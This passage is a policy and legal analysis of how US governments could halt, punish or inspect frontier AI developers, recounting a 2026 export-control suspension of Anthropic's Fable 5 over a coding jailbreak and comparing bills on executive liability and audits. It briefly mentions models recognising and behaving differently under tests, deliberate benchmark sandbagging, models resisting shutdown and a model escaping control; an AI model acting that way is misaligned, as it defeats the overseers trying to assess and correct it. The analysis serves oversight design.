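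The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden used its information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Another provision protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Rival developers could use it to agree on a joint pause, which courts might otherwise treat as a cartel.

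The Act's power to allocate materials and services comes closest to a halt power. The government could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize less dangerous work. The Institute for Law & AI considers this unlikely and calls it unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators rather than to halt any activity. When the memorandum appeared, Congress had renewed the Act only until September 2025, so any use now would depend on a later renewal.

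The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency that arises substantially abroad. The president could use it to require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would include a model's weights in that category. The Act is also poorly suited to a purely domestic danger, such as a model that has escaped control inside a data centre in Texas.

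Export controls work faster than either. The Commerce Department can notify a company by an "is informed" letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. In August 2022 the department used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. But export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has already published without restrictions, so they do little to restrict open models. A ban on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software.

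### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a small group of trusted partners used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

The letter required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

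Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

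The evidence came from Amazon researchers, whose method had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the halt removed almost no capability from the world. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

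The government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June. The strongest defence came from outside the government, in Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which sets out the argument that officials who fear that foreigners could gain dangerous cyber capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a sound reason to act on thin evidence for a few days, but it weakens with each week that nobody tests the evidence.

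Anthropic negotiated with the department without a formal hearing and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The company says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

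On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to a department letter reported by Tech Policy Press. On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his letter he said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes earlier government access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

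### A legal basis that no court examined

The letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the other concerns exports for military intelligence use by a specified group of countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered citizens of every foreign country and did not say what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

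It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The department's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable's answers, and so extract some of the technology without seeing it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government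 and considers its authority plausible but the facts unclear.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm. A later challenger would have almost no precedent to rely on and limited grounds for a challenge. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, but it generally cannot argue that the evidence was too weak.

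By then, the government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The defence secretary had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have disagreed about whether to suspend that designation, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Commerce had disclosed so little that outsiders could not easily rule out that the June order was a reprisal, though none of this proves it was.

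### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress says that the export controls on Anthropic and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 together have the same effect as a licensing system, though no single step creates one. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The claim is a fair description of what happened to those two companies. In June officials forced an Anthropic model off the market and got OpenAI to postpone a general release until they were satisfied, much as a licensing authority could have done. The order to Anthropic took the form of a licence requirement. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic.

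The claim overstates how far this power extends. No law requires developers to apply before they launch a model, so officials have to notice it and decide to intervene. Export controls also restrict only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell which users were American, and developers now have a strong incentive to verify nationality. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies that build on these models to review which foreign nationals can access them. Once a developer can check nationality reliably, the same letter would leave a dangerous model available to more than 300 million people. American staff could also keep training and using it internally.

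The administration therefore has something closer to an improvised power of suspension than to a licensing system. This power exposes developers to much of the uncertainty of licensing without giving the public a safety standard or any assurance that someone examines each new model.

### Speed, evidence and abuse

| Instrument | Speed | Evidence required | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
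| Agency order (FRONTIER Act, section 8) | Immediate | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Fixed end dates, but usually no judge until a final order |
| Court order (Anthropic's draft) | Possibly the same day for a short order, often weeks for a longer one | Enough to persuade a judge of an imminent risk from one of three dangers | A judge decides before the halt |
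| Export-control letter (June 2026) | Immediate; Anthropic complied within hours | None that Commerce had to disclose | No end date, no hearing and very limited court review |

The June case would have gone differently before a judge applying Anthropic's draft. Commerce would have had to produce the Amazon report, and Anthropic could have replied that older models did the same things. The judge would probably have refused a halt unless the government had stronger, undisclosed evidence. Requiring a judge's approval is good protection against a mistaken or vindictive order, but it also means Anthropic has proposed a rule under which it would probably have won its own dispute.

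The Hugging Face intrusion in July shows the problem with that rule. Two of the three listed dangers were present, and a judge could have acted within a day of OpenAI's admission. But the casualty threshold, already an obstacle under the FRONTIER Act, would have been even harder to meet if Commerce also had to show that the harm was imminent. An export-control letter would have been useless because the danger came from agents running inside an American company, not foreign customers.

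In both cases the strict trigger matters more than the judge. Congress could keep the judge's role and adopt a lower threshold, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths or $100 million.

It could also let officials act first but require them to justify the action quickly. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days and stop the surveillance if the court refuses. A similar rule for AI would make the government go to court, instead of leaving the developer to sue. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to defend its order before a judge by 19 June, eleven days before it lifted the controls.

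## The case for criminal liability of executives

An order to stop a model works only if the people running the company obey it. Supporters of criminal liability doubt that company fines give executives enough reason to obey, because shareholders pay the fine while the executives who made the decision keep their salaries and bonuses. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX. The chief executive during both of the plane's fatal crashes had left just over a year earlier with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million, and prosecutors charged no senior executive.

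The argument that fining a company does too little to deter its executives is weaker for founders. Someone who owns a tenth of a developer bears a tenth of any fine and gets a tenth of the profit from the violation, so a fine large enough to deter the company should deter that owner too. Salaried managers, however, may earn a bonus for launching on time and leave before a court imposes the fine. Companies can also often reimburse or insure executives against financial penalties, but executives must serve prison sentences themselves.

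### What each text would punish

A criminal law could punish an executive for lying to the regulator, defying an order, operating without a licence, or failing to prevent a danger. Prosecutors can prove defiance of a written order largely from documents. Proving that someone should have prevented a danger is much harder, because the jury has to decide what a careful executive would have done.

As published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act punishes only wilful violations of emergency orders. Anyone who commits a violation, or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" one, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The quoted wording lets prosecutors charge an executive who gave the instruction but did not work on the model. Section 8 doesn't mention lying, but knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a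 federal agency is already punishable by up to five years in prison (18 U.S.C. § 1001).

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, the lapsed 2024 Senate bill in AGORA's database, would also have set a maximum prison sentence of 10 years for knowingly deploying a model that the government had prohibited. Using the same model inside the company would not have been a crime, because the bill defined deployment as giving access to outsiders.

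The Center for AI Policy's 2024 text has the longest list of crimes. By Zvi's reading, the felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison and include ignoring an emergency order, training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and knowingly making false statements in an application. The misdemeanours carry six months to a year and include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny. Zvi thinks rigging a benchmark is at least as bad as lying on a form and should be a felony.

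He also noticed that a company expecting a refusal does better not to apply, because a developer that never applies for a permit commits a misdemeanour, while one that trains after being refused commits a felony. The Senate bill had the same flaw. A developer that skipped the government's review risked only a fine of up to $1 million a day, because it never received a prohibition to defy. Punishing a knowing failure to apply as severely as defiance of a refusal could fix both texts.

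The Center for AI Policy's *Release* announcing the 2024 text lists civil and criminal liability among the text's key provisions. The Center's summary of the 2025 rewrite mentions civil liability reform but no criminal offenses.

A New York Assembly bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), goes furthest towards punishing carelessness. It would require licences for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring and medical diagnosis as well as powerful general models. It would make it a crime to let a system's source code spread so widely that nobody could control its use. An employee who did this wilfully would commit a class E felony, which carries up to four years in prison in New York, and one who did it negligently would commit a misdemeanour. For financial systems and prohibited systems, even negligence would be a class C felony, which carries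 up to 15 years. Lying to the state about the same system would bring at most six months and a $500 fine, though lying seems worse than negligence.

| Text | Lying to the regulator | Defying an order or prohibition | No licence or permit | Failing to prevent a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Existing law: knowing and wilful, 5 years | Wilful, 10 years | No crime | No crime |
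| Senate bill of 2024 | Existing law, as above | Knowing, 10 years | No licence required | No crime |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Knowing, 25 years | Failing to take steps within one's power, 25 years | 1 year, or 25 after a refusal | Reckless breach of requirements that leads to a failure, 1 year |
| New York bill | Knowing, 6 months | Knowingly operating a prohibited system, 7 years | Civil penalty | Negligent loss of source code, about 1 year, or 15 for some systems |
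| Sanders–Casar bill | Not in summary | Violating the ban or pause, 20 years; no mental state in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill with the heaviest penalties for companies. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

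Under the bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams describes as losing the right to do business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and that support for it was unclear.

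Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If anything, the comparison understates those penalties, since federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority (42 U.S.C. § 2272). The bigger difference is that a person building a bomb knows it is a bomb. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. An executive might not know whether a model meets that definition until training had finished, when the crime would already be complete.

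The pause would be easier to enforce. If the law set a computing threshold and a date, a prosecutor could use the developer's own records to prove that it had trained a model above the threshold before the agency opened. The law would still have to specify whether an executive must have known about the training run to be criminally liable.

### How much an executive must know

Suppose the government orders a developer to stop testing a model's hacking skills on machines connected to the internet, and a team runs such a test anyway. Whether the chief executive is guilty depends on the mental state that the statute requires:

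- Wilful: she knew that the order forbade the test and told the team to go ahead.
- Knowing: she knew that the team was running the test on connected machines, even if she had misread the order and thought it lawful.
- Reckless: she was aware of a serious risk that the team was ignoring the order, and did nothing.
- Negligent: she had no idea, but a reasonable chief executive would have checked.
- Responsible corporate officer: she had the authority to prevent the test or put a quick end to it, and did not.

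The last standard comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, stood trial because inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He said that he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3. The prosecution had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, not that he knew about it or took part in it. A manager can argue in his defense that he was powerless to act.

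Courts have since allowed prison sentences on the same theory. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The court noted that they had been negligent, so it left open whether a blameless manager could go to prison.

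The Park doctrine would give AI executives a strong reason to find out what their staff were doing, because ignorance would be no defence. The doctrine is tolerable in food law partly because the basic offence is a misdemeanour and partly because people agree that food warehouses shouldn't have rats. There is no similar agreement on when a model is too dangerous. The doctrine could fairly apply to concrete duties, such as reporting a stolen model within 72 hours, if the sentences were short, but it would be a poor basis for the 10-year terms in the federal bills.

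The New York bill is meant to make knowledge easier to prove. Once the state had demanded that a company shut down a prohibited system, the law would presume that every officer and director knew about it, unless they showed otherwise. But in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume part of a crime and leave the defendant to disprove it. A safer rule would require the company to deliver the demand to its chief executive personally and keep a signed receipt.

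The FRONTIER Act's wilfulness requirement protects executives who make honest mistakes, but another clause stops defendants from arguing at trial that a final order was invalid. Courts ordinarily cannot review a provisional order that never becomes final, so an executive might go to prison for defying an order that no judge had examined.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar bar on contesting a rule at a criminal trial in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). It upheld a meat dealer's conviction for breaking wartime price controls, but he could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the government cannot use an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance of judicial review. Congress should let defendants contest any provisional order that no court has reviewed.

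### Named managers and signed accounts

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 punishes managers mainly for obstructing the regulator, Ofcom. When Ofcom demands information from an online platform, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company fails to comply, the manager commits an offence unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Some of the Act's information offences carry up to two years in prison.

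The Act handles child safety more cautiously. Conservative backbenchers wanted to make managers criminally liable for breaches of the child-safety duties themselves. Under the compromise that became law, Ofcom first issues a decision setting out what the company must do. The company then commits an offence if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to comply with certain child-safety requirements in that decision. Its officers are also guilty if they consented to the offence, connived at it, or caused it by neglect. An AI regulator could likewise first tell a developer which safeguard to repair and by when. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the developer had not done it.

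The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Certifying a report they know is non-compliant carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20 years and $5 million. A similar rule could require a frontier developer's chief executive to certify that a risk report includes every significant test result. This would make it hard for her to claim later that she didn't know she was responsible for asking about the results.

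However, a signature does not prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count in 2005.

### Does personal liability change conduct?

The cleanest evidence that personal liability makes executives more careful comes from nineteenth-century banking. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their banks failed. Their banks borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and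 lost more capital in the depression of 1873–78. Because a banker's wedding date otherwise has little to do with how he runs a bank, the difference in liability probably explains these results. However, those bankers stood to lose money automatically when a bank failed, whereas criminal penalties apply only if prosecutors prove that an executive committed a crime.

Evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is less encouraging. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared how American companies manipulated their earnings before and after 2002. Manipulation through accounting estimates fell after the law passed, but companies turned instead to real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, which are harder to prosecute. The study has no comparison group of companies exempt from the law, and the Act also changed auditing, so they cannot isolate the effect of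 the threat of prison. An AI developer's staff might respond similarly, for example by not running a test whose result they would have to report.

Executives face more personal risk than the case for criminal liability suggests. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom federal authorities held responsible for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years. These figures cover only people the government caught, so they don't measure how many others the threat deterred.

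Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) pooled dozens of studies of corporate crime and found that punishment alone had little deterrent effect, but that combining several measures, such as inspections and penalties, had a clearer one. Long prison sentences would therefore add little to an AI law if nobody could detect the crime.

### The pilot whom a jury acquitted

Prosecutors charged one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been the aircraft's chief technical pilot and dealt with the FAA officials who decided what training its pilots would need. Prosecutors accused him of trying to spare airlines the cost of more training by deceiving those officials about MCAS, the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes. In a 2016 message he had written that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him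 how they had expanded the software and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him in less than two hours.

Critics say this case shows how a large company can divide up knowledge until no single person has a guilty mind. The engineers knew what the software did, the pilot talked to the regulator, and the executives could say they relied on both. It was also not unusual for executives to escape charges. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors had spared companies a conviction. He found that prosecutors had charged any individual in only about a third of the cases.

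Chief executives are sometimes imprisoned over safety violations, as Don Blankenship of Massey Energy was. He ran the company when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break safety standards, but acquitted him of the felony charges of lying. He served a year, the maximum for the misdemeanour. The daily reports he received on the mine's safety violations mattered because they linked him to what was happening underground. An AI law could create the same link by requiring developers to report serious test failures to the chief executive and keep a record that she received the reports.

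The wording of an offence also affects who is prosecuted. The New York bill names employees alongside officers and directors, and Ro Khanna's planned federal bill also targets employees. Zvi hopes that prosecutors would work up from the engineer to whoever gave the order. Prosecutors often do this by offering the junior person a deal, but this approach depends on evidence that an order existed, so placing a duty on the chief executive by name is more reliable.

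### Incidents that nobody reports

Fear of prison can make people hide mistakes. Denmark had this problem in air traffic control, where staff who reported their own errors risked punishment. A 2001 law protected controllers who reported promptly, with exceptions such as gross negligence, and made it an offence not to report. According to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year.

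If failing to prevent a danger were a crime, an executive who reported an escaped AI model would be supplying evidence against herself. This is a strong argument against criminalizing such failures, but a much weaker one against criminalizing lying to regulators or defying their orders, since she could avoid those crimes by telling the truth and obeying. Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, concealed a 2016 theft of data on about 57 million users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. The charges concerned the concealment, so he would have been safer reporting the breach.

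### Who would take the job

Companies also warn that good people will refuse senior posts or move abroad. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) studied more than 8,000 companies and found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, directors' pay rose and insurance premiums for directors and officers roughly doubled. Boards still grew larger, with more lawyers and financial experts and fewer serving executives.

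Frontier developers can easily afford higher pay, but they would find it harder to replace a researcher who left because an honest mistake could mean prison. The New York bill's 15-year maximum for negligence would give such a researcher good reason to leave. A wilfulness standard largely removes that fear. The remaining risk is that a careful safety chief declines to sign the reports and the company appoints someone more compliant. Congress could prevent this by requiring the chief executive to sign them, since a company can't leave that post empty.

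## Can a regulator find out? Inspection, audits and reporting

A regulator cannot fine a developer, revoke its licence or prosecute its managers over something it never discovers. Most people who want frontier developers regulated agree that outsiders should check on them, but disagree about which outsiders. The main candidates are government inspectors, government-licensed private assessors, and testers who get the model shortly before its release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits, but did not say whether officials or private firms should carry them out.

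### What there is to inspect

A developer has at least five things worth inspecting:

- Training records, such as computing logs and invoices, show whether a model passed a legal threshold like 10^26 operations.
- Test results show what the model could do, and whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.
- Security controls determine who can copy the weights.
- Records of internal use show what the model does inside the company, where no customer would notice a problem.
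- The model itself can be questioned or, if the inspector has the weights, retrained to see how easily its safeguards come off.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessors of AI developers currently lack the extensive access to non-public information that auditors in older industries have. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

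Inspectors can check test results by repeating a sample of them. If a developer hands over N results, k of them false, and the inspector repeats n at random, the chance of picking at least one false result is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 results and five of them false, repeating 20 gives a 41% chance of picking a false one, and repeating 60 gives 84%. No sample can include a result that the developer left off the list, however. Inspectors therefore also need the computing logs, which may show that a test ran even if someone later deleted the result.

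A model may also behave differently under inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The deception was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. An inspector who sees only test results could miss a change in behaviour, so records of ordinary use matter too.

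### Government inspectors

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model through a software connection or other technical means, including access to source code, and appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission may use Article 92 only if the documents and information are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can fine a developer that refuses to provide the information or access.

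The Commission sent its first binding information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. This is a modest start, because a developer that is hiding something can leave it out of the reply. Neither article lets officials enter a developer's premises, whereas in competition cases the Commission's inspectors can arrive unannounced, seal offices and copy records.

Some American proposals would station officials permanently inside AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would embed a team of federal examiners at each company developing the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models. It takes the idea from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon also stations staff in its contractors' factories. ARI also wants the government to examine every covered developer from the outset.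 Private assessors could supplement this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

Resident examiners can question a decision while the company is still making it, and employees know whom to approach with a concern. But an examiner who works alongside the same engineers for years may start to adopt their views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant for this reason.

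### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts what US officials can inspect without a judge's approval. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it also made such warrants easy to get. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, even if it doesn't suspect a violation, and it can apply without warning the company.

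*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry, in that case car dismantling. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the surprise inspections must be necessary, and the statute must limit when, where and what officials may search. The Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), where it counted only four qualifying industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and car dismantling) and refused to add hotels.

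Frontier AI would probably not qualify today, because no federal law regulates its developers in much detail. But its newness alone would not disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that if only the length of regulation counted, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. A licensing law with detailed safety rules and regular inspections would therefore give the government a better argument than a law that only requires registration.

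Congress has little reason to risk authorizing inspections without a warrant, because an agency could get a warrant for a surprise visit within a day or so, and most inspections of an AI developer need no surprise. For records demands, *Patel* requires only that the company can ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being punished for refusing. An AI statute could allow such a review and require the company to preserve the records in the meantime.

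Using private assessors would not entirely avoid Fourth Amendment limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches. The same reasoning might apply to an assessor whom the law requires a developer to accept.

### Private assessors with a federal licence

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on IVOs instead of government inspectors. A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The IVO has seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, and 72 hours to report an imminent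 catastrophic risk.

Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding or follow up a safety incident. It can demand the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. But the bill gives Commerce officials no right to enter a developer's offices or test a model themselves, so they would depend on the IVO's competence.

The annual compliance audit, which the bill also requires of smaller companies in the "large" tier, is weaker. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version. The bill is inconsistent about which version Commerce receives. One clause gives the department only the redacted audit, but another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with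 redactions.

An IVO has a strong reason to report weak safeguards. Commerce must revoke the IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO reported the weakness, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the developer failed to make it. Commerce must also revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence or departs seriously from its approved plan.

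Losing its licence is almost the only penalty an IVO faces. Victims of a catastrophe can sue it only for wilful misconduct, and an IVO that followed section 5 and Commerce's rules cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in a report, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers. The immunity has a fair case behind it, since no small firm could insure itself against a disaster costing billions, but that is no reason to exempt IVOs from fines for lying. Congress could add such fines without changing the immunity.

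California legislators have tried two other approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if sued for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and the public could report their misconduct. Enrolment would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not show that an auditor is competent.

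### Who pays the assessor

The FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing and paying it. Commerce would write rules on conflicts of interest, and the bill forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result. But only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO, and an assessor with only two clients would have a strong financial reason to avoid losing either, even if its fee didn't depend on its findings.

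A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported only 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

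Congress could copy most of this. Commerce could assign IVOs to developers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second IVO repeat part of each assessment. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a safety framework, so the repeated checks would work best on things like test results. Random assignment also requires several competent assessors. Section 7 of the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on how many there are and how independent they are of the industry.

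Developers can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team that reports directly to the board and complements outside evaluations. The team would probably give outside assessors better records, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, because its members would still work for the company.

### Testing before release

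Several proposals would have someone examine a model before its public release. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days to review models before release. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 29 September.

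Warner had introduced a milder bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could also try the model against their own systems in a secure test-bed. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill would not require the government's approval or make the developer fix anything. After the 21 days, a developer could therefore release the model regardless of what the NSA had found, even if it had no findings yet.

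The July bill also covers models based on what they can do rather than how much computing went into them, so it would include a small but dangerous model. But a developer would have to decide before the test whether its model was dangerous enough to hand over, and that is much of what the test is meant to establish. A new board would develop evaluations to settle this, but until it did, developers could reasonably disagree about who was covered.

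The US government already has a voluntary form of inspection. Executive Order 14409 told an NSA-led group to arrange access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such reviews in principle but objects to their secrecy. She points out that the government has long published the encryption key lengths that trigger an export review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI, so that developers would know whether they were covered without learning how to beat the test.

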